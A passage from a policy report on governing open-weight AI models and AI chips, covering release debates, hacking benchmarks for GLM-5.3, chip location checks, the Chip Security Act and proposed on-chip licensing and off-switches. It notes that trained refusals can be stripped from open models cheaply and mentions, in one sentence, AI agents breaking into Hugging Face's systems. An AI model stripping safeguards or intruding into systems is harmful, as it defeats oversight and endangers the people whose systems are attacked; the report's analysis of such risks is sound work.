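Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whatever they were used for, and might give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. The veto is therefore little evidence of whether a shutdown duty limited in this way would work.

### Should a removable safeguard count?

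Everyone in the debate accepts that release is irreversible, so the disagreement is about the decision to release. Some argue that developers should treat a safeguard that won't last as absent when deciding whether to release a model. According to an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, people can probably remove the guardrails from every open-weight model, so releasing one may be catastrophic and irreversible.

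Others argue that a developer should consider both the benefits of a release and its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. Open weights let researchers study a model's internals and let a hospital keep its records on site. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes projects that commercial developers might never have pursued, such as speech models for the Māori language and an app that diagnoses cassava disease without a phone signal.

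Companies on both sides have a financial interest. Anthropic, which urges caution, sells access to closed models, while Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang wants more open American models, sells the chips that run them.

The two positions are more compatible than they look, because the first concerns how to test a model and the second how to decide what to do with the result. OpenAI applied both before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as possible. They trained one version on tasks related to biological threats, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges. They then compared these versions with other open and closed models. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss wasn't substantially more dangerous than existing models, and released it.

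There is a strong case for treating removable safeguards as absent in testing. If removal takes ten minutes or $1,200, testers learn little from the intact model about what an attacker will have. But some safeguards, such as data filtering, take real effort to undo, and treating them as absent is too crude. Developers should get credit for how much work an attacker must do to undo a safeguard, as measured by someone who didn't design it. By that measure, they should currently get almost no credit for trained refusals.

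The marginal risk of an open-weight model depends on what we compare it with. A closed model of equal ability is less useful to an attacker because it comes with live filters, monitoring and account bans. The fairest comparison is therefore with the best open-weight model already available.

Even this comparison has a flaw, because every release changes the baseline for the next one. A rule might allow a release if the new model can complete at most five more attack tasks out of 100 than the best existing open model. If that model completes 10 tasks, and ten developers in turn each release a model that completes five more than the last, every release obeys the rule, but attackers end up with a model that completes 60.

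*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, criticizes OpenAI for judging gpt-oss against "a moving target", by its own internal standards and without outside oversight. A fixed limit, such as a maximum number of attack tasks that an open model may be able to complete, would stop the accepted level of risk from gradually rising as new models are released. If a model stayed below that limit, its developer could still judge it by comparison with existing models.

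Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a more careful use of the argument. Before the American company released its Inkling models in July 2026, it tested them itself, gave four outside organisations early access, and retrained the models to bring out their most harmful abilities. It concluded that they were unlikely to add materially to the risk from existing open models. It called such a finding "important but not sufficient", and also considered whether Inkling might make existing harms easier to cause, for example because it is easy to customise.

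### What the current gap implies

How much a release adds depends partly on how far open models are behind closed ones. Recent estimates differ because they measure different abilities.

| Estimate | What it measures | How far open models are behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days; 177 days for the best US open model |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
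| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, on GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open model with the first public closed model to reach the same score. The research organisation Epoch AI gives a similar general estimate. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports a wider gap in hacking, which AISI measured at six to ten months through most of 2025. All four estimates exclude unreleased models, so open models are probably further behind the most capable models in existence.

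These figures support the marginal-risk argument for models that are behind the best open ones. The leading open model in early December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, and the best American one was Amazon's Ergo. If Amazon had kept Ergo private, attackers could still have downloaded the more capable Kimi. For the same reason, any one country can achieve only so much by restraining its own developers.

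The argument is much weaker for a model that moves ahead of all other open models, as GLM-5.3 did in hacking. Anthropic compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release in April because of its hacking ability. As Vonk reports, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. In a second test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4% of cases and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 scored zero. So the release gave attackers the first open model that could do this.

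In June, CEPS considered a pessimistic scenario in which an open model equal to Mythos would appear within 18 months. GLM-5.3 came close to equaling Mythos in less than three months.

The predicted wave of attacks hasn't been visible so far. On 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This counts against the claim that release leads to immediate disaster. But a month is short, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. Weaker safeguards and monitoring on an open model also leave less evidence of misuse to find.

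An earlier test had also suggested that the alarm was exaggerated, but GLM-5.3's results two months later show how quickly such reassurance can go out of date. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that US and UK government testers found in July that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, did not achieve the most severe kind of break-in on any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20.

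Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can prevent millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both could be right, since most hospitals have far fewer expert engineers than Hugging Face.

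Whether defenders can fix flaws before attackers exploit them depends largely on how much time they get. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders about five months before GLM-5.3's weights came out, and those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Fasano and colleagues. Z.ai also delayed the weights, first giving GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But that stage lasted only a few weeks. If a supplier of hospital software needed two months to fix a flaw and its customers needed another two to install the update, they could finish before the weights came out if the supplier had Mythos Preview from the start, but not if it had to wait for GLM-5.3.

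A staged release gives a developer its last chance to use safeguards that depend on control of the model. While it still runs the model on its own servers, the developer can watch how people misuse it, fix faults for all users, and cancel the release of the weights if the results are bad enough.

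## Checking where exported chips are

It is at least possible to locate an AI chip, because it can only be in one place at a time, unlike a published model, which can be copied anywhere. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and several other countries. When it allows a sale elsewhere, it relies on the chips staying with the approved buyer.

Exported chips often end up where they aren't allowed to be. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is enough for one or two of the most powerful AI supercomputers of early 2026.

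The estimate is very uncertain, because prosecutors and journalists have uncovered only a little over ten smuggling schemes and researchers have to extrapolate from those. Epoch AI makes two estimates, one from evidence of chips leaving the legal supply chain and one from evidence of vendors selling them inside China. The two should roughly agree, since every smuggled chip goes through both stages, but neither directly shows how much smuggling remains hidden. For example, 100,000 known smuggled chips would mean a total of 200,000 if half of all smuggled chips were still hidden, and a million if nine-tenths were.

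The way companies sell chips makes diversion easier. US companies design most of these chips, but factories abroad make them, and a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, describes a typical scheme in which a shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments can range from a handful of chips to 10,000. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that traces illicit trade, identified 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

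The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, looks for diversion in trade records, intelligence reports and tips, and sends officers to visit some buyers. These methods catch smugglers, but BIS has few staff for the number of chips involved. Location verification, or checking where a chip is after its sale, could help officers decide where to look.

### How a ping check works

Satellite positioning systems such as GPS can locate a device to within a few metres, but their signals may not reach the inside of a data centre. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that someone can fake the signals with about $200 of equipment. IAPS prefers a method that times a message between the chip and a landmark, which is a server in a known place.

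Suppose an exporter has sold a chip to a data centre in Malaysia, and the nearest landmark is in Singapore. The check has four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The landmark stops the clock and confirms that the signature belongs to that chip.
4. The landmark converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

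The random number prevents the owner from preparing an answer in advance. The signature, a form of attestation, prevents a different chip from answering. According to Transformer, researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100.

The last step takes one line of arithmetic. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds and signals travel *v* kilometres per millisecond, the chip can be no farther away than

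*d* = *v* × *t* / 2

Light in an ordinary glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. The message travels both ways, so a round trip of 5 ms puts the chip within 200 × 5 / 2 = 500 km of Singapore. Shenzhen, the Chinese city where vendors have openly sold smuggled chips, is about 2,600 km away. A reply from there would take at least 26 ms, so the chip can't be in Shenzhen.

But radio and laser links don't send signals through glass, so their signals travel at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. Nothing can travel faster, so using the vacuum speed gives a safer bound. At that speed, the 5 ms reply puts the chip within 750 km, which still rules out Shenzhen. The table shows how slower replies change the result.

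| Round trip to Singapore | Farthest distance, fibre speed | Farthest distance, vacuum speed | Is Shenzhen ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km | Yes |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km | Yes |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Yes |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only if the message went by ordinary fibre |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | No |

The chip is usually much closer than these figures suggest, because cables take detours, network equipment briefly holds messages, and the chip needs time to sign. A landmark could allow for these delays to get a tighter estimate, but a smuggler could exploit the allowance by using a faster connection. IAPS gives the example of dark fibre, spare cable that a company can use privately, without other people's traffic slowing it down.

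Suppose the landmark's distance calculation uses a speed of 100 km per millisecond, on the assumption that ordinary internet traffic travels no faster. A smuggler with a perfectly straight private line from Shenzhen could reply in 26 ms, and the calculation would put the chip at most 1,300 km away, about as far as southern Vietnam. Using the speed of light in a vacuum would give a bound of 3,900 km, which doesn't rule out China.

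A smuggler can delay a reply, for example by holding it for 50 ms, but this makes the chip seem farther away, which only attracts attention. To make the chip seem nearer, the smuggler would have to send the reply faster than light. Putting another computer next to the landmark doesn't help, because it doesn't have the chip's secret key and has to forward the random number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature. The check works only if the key stays inside the chip, since anyone who extracted it could answer from anywhere.

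The method is less useful near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a landmark in Hanoi would need a reply within roughly 0.9 ms to rule out a move across the border. IAPS expects such methods to locate a chip to within about 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the technique and the network. That is often enough to identify the country but not the building, so a chip could move to a different company across town undetected.

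### Chips that don't answer

A fast reply proves that a chip is near the landmark, but a slow reply or none at all doesn't prove that it is in China. The network may be congested, or the chip may be switched off, in a warehouse or under repair. The check therefore needs a registry that lists each exported chip, its owner and where it should be. Without one, nobody would notice that a chip had stopped replying.

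Suppose a registry lists 500,000 chips, of which smugglers have taken 5,000 to China. None of those 5,000 can reply fast enough to pass the check. In a given week, 2% of the other 495,000, or 9,900 chips, fail too, for innocent reasons. The check leaves 14,900 chips unconfirmed, and about one in three of them is in China. If inspectors picked chips at random from the whole registry, only one in a hundred would be in China.

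Waiting makes the list more useful. If honest owners fix 90% of their failures within 30 days, 990 of their chips remain on it, and five out of six unconfirmed chips are smuggled. But waiting also gives the smugglers a month to close the shell company. Inspectors don't always need to wait that long, because smuggled chips tend to disappear in batches. If 2,000 chips bought by one new distributor all stop responding on the same day, that is much more suspicious than 2,000 failures spread across 400 universities.

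Older chips are harder to check. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that Nvidia needs only to issue a firmware update, because the chips already have the hardware to communicate. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told Transformer that Nvidia's own documentation shows that the necessary key is already inside the processors. An update could therefore cover many of the chips already in use without replacing them. But the owner has to install it, and someone with smuggled chips in Shenzhen has no reason to. If chips have already been smuggled, a check can usually only confirm that they are missing.

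Chips on air-gapped networks can't respond to pings either, because a landmark can't reach them. Someone has to visit the site and compare serial numbers with the registry. A smuggler could claim that a site is air-gapped to avoid ping checks, so a regulator should exempt a site only if it admits inspectors. Some military and intelligence customers would refuse, and the regulator would have to rely on their assurances about where their chips are.

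### What a working scheme would take

*Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the most detailed assessment so far. It assesses physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and several ways of locating a chip electronically, including ping checks. The criteria were whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and ping checks met all four.

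None of the other methods was secure enough. For example, a dishonest owner could enter false records in inventory software or choose what the camera shows on a video call.

CSET's researchers then simulated over 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of the two remaining methods, physical inspections and ping checks. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping checks did. This strongly favors ping checks, though a simulation can't predict every trick smugglers will try. CSET still wants a small number of inspections to follow up leads.

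In CSET's recommended design, a single body knows where each chip should be, even after several resales, and reports any chip that is somewhere else. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. An independent company certified by BIS runs the landmarks and the servers that collect the results, so that no chip maker has to police its own customers. CSET would phase this in, with BIS first letting each company choose any method that met the four criteria. After a trial period, BIS could require the best method or leave the choice open.

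CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS had estimated that a software scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. But Transformer cites a much higher IAPS estimate, that good coverage of the world's major data centres would take 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. The servers alone would then cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Using existing cloud servers could reduce this, and the H100 demonstration used some of Google's.

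These figures are all small compared with the trade in smuggled chips. The Financial Times found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months, and $12.5 million is about one-eightieth of that. However, the low estimate of $1 million covers only the software scheme. A government would also have to pay for a registry, inspectors and staff to contact the owners of thousands of chips that hadn't responded, so the real budget would be much larger.

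CSET supports location checks with reservations. It expects them to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that they have significant shortcomings to which policymakers have paid too little attention. CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. Location checks provide detection, but stopping a chip from working would take a separate on-chip control.

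A location check also does not show who is using the chip. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that a chip in Singapore may serve customers anywhere. Chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia would pass every ping check. BIS addressed this separately in November 2026 by starting to require licences for large overseas rentals to companies headquartered in China, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*.

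### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering a location requirement since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. Eight House members from both parties introduced a matching bill. The bills would require makers of advanced AI chips to equip them with location-verification technology before export, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* adds that exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

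The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a more flexible version in March 2026. This version allows a "chip security mechanism" to be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as "periodic on-site audits or inventories". The mechanism must make it possible to reliably verify whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date the bill becomes law.

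In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who says she has no legal background, compared the deadlines in the two versions.

| Requirement | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a basic mechanism | 180 days after enactment | Within one year |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days after enactment | Within one year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |
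| Imposing the stronger mechanisms | Commerce "shall" require them | Commerce "may", within two years of the assessment |

If the bill became law in December 2026, basic mechanisms might not be required until December 2027, and stronger ones might not be required until late 2030. The Commerce Department could move faster, since these dates assume it takes the maximum time allowed.

The words about practicability form a feasibility clause, which limits a legal duty to what is technically possible or practicable. Unusually, this clause fixes the test at a single date. If a much better technique appeared six months after enactment, Commerce couldn't rely on this provision to require it and would have to use the slower procedure for stronger mechanisms.

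The list of alternatives makes the duty easier to meet, but some alternatives are much weaker than others. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, emphasises in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill doesn't require a kill switch. It presents on-site audits as the solution for air-gapped data centres, and they are probably the only one for those sites. But Rehman points out that "periodic" audits needn't be random. An owner who knows that inspectors come every March can borrow chips in February to pass the inspection. A ping check doesn't have this weakness, since a landmark can easily repeat it every hour.

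It also matters who chooses the method. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* praises the bill for letting companies choose, while Rehman reads the bill as leaving the choice to the Commerce Department. If companies choose, those with the most to hide will pick the method that is easiest to evade. CSET's trial period would let companies choose only among methods that met CSET's four criteria.

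The bill is fairly strict about unanswered checks. Commerce would have to write a rule requiring a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still where the law allows, after a reasonable time for repairs. In the example above, that could mean 14,900 reports if the rule allowed one week for repairs, or 5,990 if it allowed 30 days. However, the bill lets Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and user but doesn't require it to. Without that record, BIS would have to depend on exporters to notice what was missing.

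The duty also applies only when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. It doesn't cover chips that stay with their present owners abroad, so its coverage would grow only as companies sold new chips and owners transferred old ones.

In July 2026 the bill's supporters tried to add it to the annual defence bill, along with two other measures against China, after failing to add it to the previous year's. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports the new attempt and Beijing's objection. The defence bill is a useful vehicle because Congress has passed one every year for over half a century.

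On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three measures. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Leaders expected to release the defence bill within days, and Congress still had to vote on it.

Faisal describes the Chip Security Act in the package as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring". Inventory monitoring could mean that an outsider visits the site and counts the chips, or that the owner keeps a spreadsheet. Only the outsider's count would meet CSET's criteria, so how much the law achieves could depend on the wording of the final text or of Commerce's later rules.

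### The dispute over feasibility

The chip industry has opposed the bill from the beginning. In July 2025 several trade groups, including the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), called its tracking requirements burdensome and asked Congress to fully review whether they were technically feasible. In March 2026 the SIA wrote that the requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

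Nvidia belongs to the SIA, but Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, says the company told him something different in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) says Foster told the magazine that when he and Nvidia discussed technical safeguards, its reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". He said Nvidia never put this in writing. The company didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

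This is weak evidence on its own, because Foster wants the bill to pass and is describing an unrecorded conversation. But he is a physicist who has designed chips, and independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that the technology was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products.

The two sides may also mean different things by "feasible". Sending a timed message to a chip is clearly possible. Changing a chip's design takes two to three years, so no company could have done it within the 180 days the original bill allowed. IAPS thought a software version might take as little as six months. A system that no foreign government could defeat probably isn't possible. The SIA's warning is reasonable if Congress wants new hardware quickly or complete security, but not if it wants software that finds most missing chips.

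The March 2026 version weakens the objection further because it would let an exporter comply by sending auditors to its customers, even if no chip responded to a ping. Companies have counted their stock for centuries, though these audits might be expensive and some customers might refuse them.

Nvidia has publicly objected more on grounds of security and trust than feasibility. In 2025 Chinese authorities questioned whether its chips were secure, and the company replied that they contained no kill switches and no backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to get in. It fears that foreign customers will avoid chips they suspect the US government can access or disable, and that rivals such as Huawei will gain customers.

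Supporters of the bill point out that its text says it may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip, such as "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A ping check also reveals only a chip's rough location, not the data it is processing. IAPS describes the check as a way for owners to make verifiable claims about their chips, and says it could reduce the need for broad export bans. For example, a Malaysian company that could prove its chips were still in Malaysia might find it easier to buy more.

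This answers the technical objection better than the commercial one. A customer in Jakarta would have to install American firmware that regularly reports to servers approved by an American agency. The present bill rules out a kill switch, but a later Congress could allow one, and a firmware update could add it. Each new function that communicates externally also gives hackers another target. Independent inspection of the code and its updates would reduce these worries but not remove them.

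Nvidia has built its own location tool. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software for monitoring chips across data centres, and confirmed that the software could indicate which country they were in. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that buy AI chips and rent them out) outside the United States, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Three days later, at a Senate Banking Committee hearing, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion.

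Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their locations from server reports and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The industry can no longer easily claim that checking locations with software is infeasible, because Nvidia, its largest member, requires customers to do it. That requirement doesn't show that the tool can withstand a customer who cheats. A dishonest owner might alter what its own servers report, though a signed and timed reply is much harder to fake.

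Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. It also cites CSET's estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. The tool covers 100,000 chips, fewer than a quarter of the number smugglers may have taken to China in two years.

The requirement could still help where a cloud company itself is the problem. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting that suggested Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported from Nvidia. A tool that regularly counted and located those chips might have revealed such a gap early.

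Nvidia has a conflict of interest as both seller and inspector, because it has already been paid for every diverted chip it finds, and the chip may have been diverted by a customer that wants to buy more. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that a new compliance chief will answer to both Huang and the board. This may reduce the conflict, but CSET's independent operator would reduce it more.

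Nvidia can refuse to sell more chips to a cloud company that won't install the software. This is a powerful sanction, but it matters much less to a shell company that plans to buy once and disappear.

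## On-chip metering, licensing and shut-off

A location check can reveal that a chip has gone missing, but the chip still works for whoever has it. An on-chip control is a function in the chip or its firmware that measures, reports or limits what the chip does, so the control could keep working after a smuggler takes the chip.

Several proposals for AI treaties assume that such controls will exist. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent anyone in the world from training a model with more than an agreed amount of computation. The plan relies partly on chips that stop after a fixed number of operations, need a licence to run, or connect at full speed only to approved chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of these mechanisms aren't ready to deploy.

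### What the chips would have to do

A meter counts the arithmetic operations a chip performs. Regulators want one because they currently have to take developers' word for how much computation went into a model. But the count from a single chip says very little. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. To reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, it would need

10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds

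or almost 800 years. A developer would instead run about 2,900 such chips for 100 days. Somebody therefore has to add up the counts from thousands of chips and establish which of them worked on the same model. A chip that spends the year answering customers' questions also builds up a high count, so a large number doesn't prove that anyone trained anything.

Licensing goes further, because the chip works only while it has permission. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this offline licensing. The licence is a signed file that the chip can check by itself, so the chip needs no connection between renewals. This would suit air-gapped networks, where someone could carry in a new licence on a disk. RAND researchers described a version in which the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when the licence expires.

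A licence can limit how much a chip computes, but not what the computation is used for. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes licences with a budget and an expiry date. In that scheme, the chip only compares its meter with the budget, and any judgement about whether an AI system has harmed people and institutions is made outside the chip.

Some proposals would limit the speed of the links between chips. Chips that train one model normally exchange data constantly, so slow links would make it hard to combine thousands of them. One idea, which Ansari traces to a request for comment from the US export control bureau, would limit a chip to less than one gigabyte per second when it communicates outside an approved group. But developers are learning to train with much less communication. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.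 The computers that trained one of these models, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Nobody has published a speed limit that would stop the largest training runs and still let scientists use supercomputers.

An off-switch stops the chip altogether. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a "deadman's switch", which turns the chip off unless it keeps receiving permission. A switch that waited for an "off" signal would be useless against thieves, who could simply shield the chip from all signals. Petrie would put thousands of small security blocks on each chip, and each would go through the same four steps:

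1. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to the authority that issues licences.
2. If the authority approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block shuts down the part of the chip it controls.

The random number stops the owner from reusing an old licence. Each block controls something small but essential, such as a switch that directs data left or right, so the chip produces wrong results if even a few blocks shut down.

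The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a secure enclosure with a second, general-purpose chip called a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could then sign statements about the AI chip's work. Processors on many chips could combine their records to confirm, for example, that a model was trained with less than a given amount of computation, without revealing the exact figure or how the developer trained it.

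The guarantee processor could also enforce rules that its owner or a group of governments could update. Being able to update the rules is its main advantage over a fixed limit, which engineers would have to choose years before anyone knew which uses were dangerous. To make sure that updates are installed, the processor could block the AI chip unless someone installed new firmware regularly, such as every three months.

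### Three designs for a meter

Ansari compares three ways to build a meter that a regulator could trust.

| Design | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of small blocks (Petrie) | An attacker has to defeat most of them | No single protective barrier around them |
| One guarantee processor in an enclosure (FlexHEG) | Engineers can concentrate protection in one place | One successful attack defeats it, and it may slow the AI chip |
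| Counters already on the chip | Cheapest and quickest | Designed for debugging, so easiest to manipulate |

Petrie estimates that each of the small blocks needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari suspects that the estimate is too low, because makers of bank cards and payment terminals have found that protecting such circuits against attack takes extra space and power.

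Ansari suggests using the existing counters for domestic rules, where cloud companies mostly cooperate, and developing the enclosed processor for agreements between governments that don't trust each other. This is sensible as long as nobody treats the counters as evidence that a government is complying with a treaty. A government secretly breaking a treaty has much more reason to falsify them than a cooperative cloud company does. Nobody has yet manufactured either of the two new designs or tested it against physical attacks.

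### How ready the controls are

To judge readiness, Ansari reviewed research from 2022 to 2026 on computer hardware and AI policy, and merged overlapping proposals into 20 mechanisms. Seven monitor what chips do, six verify claims about them and seven enforce rules. Ansari then rated each on a four-point scale:

- currently deployable, if a production system or working prototype exists;
- near-term, if it needs engineering but no fundamental research;
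- requires R&D, if it is plausible but has no working prototype;
- speculative, if it is only a concept.

Some mechanisms got more than one rating because different versions are at different stages. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. The ratings are one researcher's judgement of published work, so they could miss secret progress at chip companies or intelligence agencies.

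Ansari also assessed how well each mechanism suited domestic regulation, agreements between two countries, a treaty among many, and industry self-regulation. Domestic regulators can already use cloud companies' records and block customers' accounts. The mechanisms most needed for a treaty are the least mature. On-chip meters, FlexHEG, embedded off-switches and proof of training all require R&D. In proof of training, a developer saves snapshots of a model during training so an inspector can rerun parts of the training and check that the results match. Limits on links between chips are speculative if the chip itself has to enforce them.

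Physical inspections and controls on chipmaking equipment both suit a treaty and are already usable, so an early agreement could rely on inspectors visiting data centres.

Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated in a 2024 report that development would take 18 months to four years, and wide deployment another four years. A project that started when Ansari published the review in April 2026 would therefore finish between October 2031 and April 2034. Ansari warns that this may be too late. A handful of governments could currently impose a design on nearly all advanced chips because very few companies can make them, but that may stop being true sometime between about 2032 and 2036.

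Newer work has changed these ratings only slightly. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) designed circuits that slow an AI chip instead of stopping it. They simulated the effect on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, by restricting its access to fast memory.

In a test, multiplying the delay in reaching one kind of memory by eight cut a language model's performance by 80% while it wrote its answer, but by only 3% while it read the prompt. Cutting the size of that memory to an eighth did almost exactly the reverse, slowing the reading of the prompt far more than the writing of the answer. A regulator would therefore need both controls to slow the whole process. Most of the non-AI programs in the test slowed far less than the language model. The changes took full effect in less than a tenth of a millisecond, and each needed very little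 new circuitry.

This is useful because a regulator could respond to a doubtful case with something milder than a complete shutdown. But Ma and colleagues have only simulated the mechanism, so hardware that slows or stops a chip still requires R&D. They also assumed that an attacker couldn't alter the chip, which is the hardest part of the problem, and they simulated models answering requests rather than being trained. Ansari's near-term rating for software location checks, however, looks out of date, because Nvidia already runs such a tool.

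### The chips already in use

New controls mostly go into new chips, so the installed base (all the chips already sold and in use) would remain uncontrolled. How much this matters depends on how quickly new chips outnumber old ones. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If that growth is steady, the total capacity in use doubles every nine months too. Suppose every new chip carries the control from a certain date. After *t* months, the uncontrolled share of all capacity is

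2^(−*t*/9)

which gives 25% after 18 months and about 6% after 36.

The formula assumes that nobody retires a chip, every manufacturer complies, and sales keep growing at the same rate. As a rough check, it implies that total capacity grows about 2.5 times in a year, close to the 2.6 times that Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports for the latest year.

The result changes a lot if an assumption fails. When sales double every nine months, one month's sales equal about 7.7% of the installed base. The third column below assumes that sales stay constant from the start date. The last column keeps the growth but assumes that a tenth of new capacity lacks the control.

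| Months after the start | All assumptions hold | Sales stop growing | A tenth of new capacity escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50% | 59% | 55% |
| 18 | 25% | 42% | 33% |
| 36 | 6% | 27% | 16% |
| 48 | 2% | 21% | 12% |

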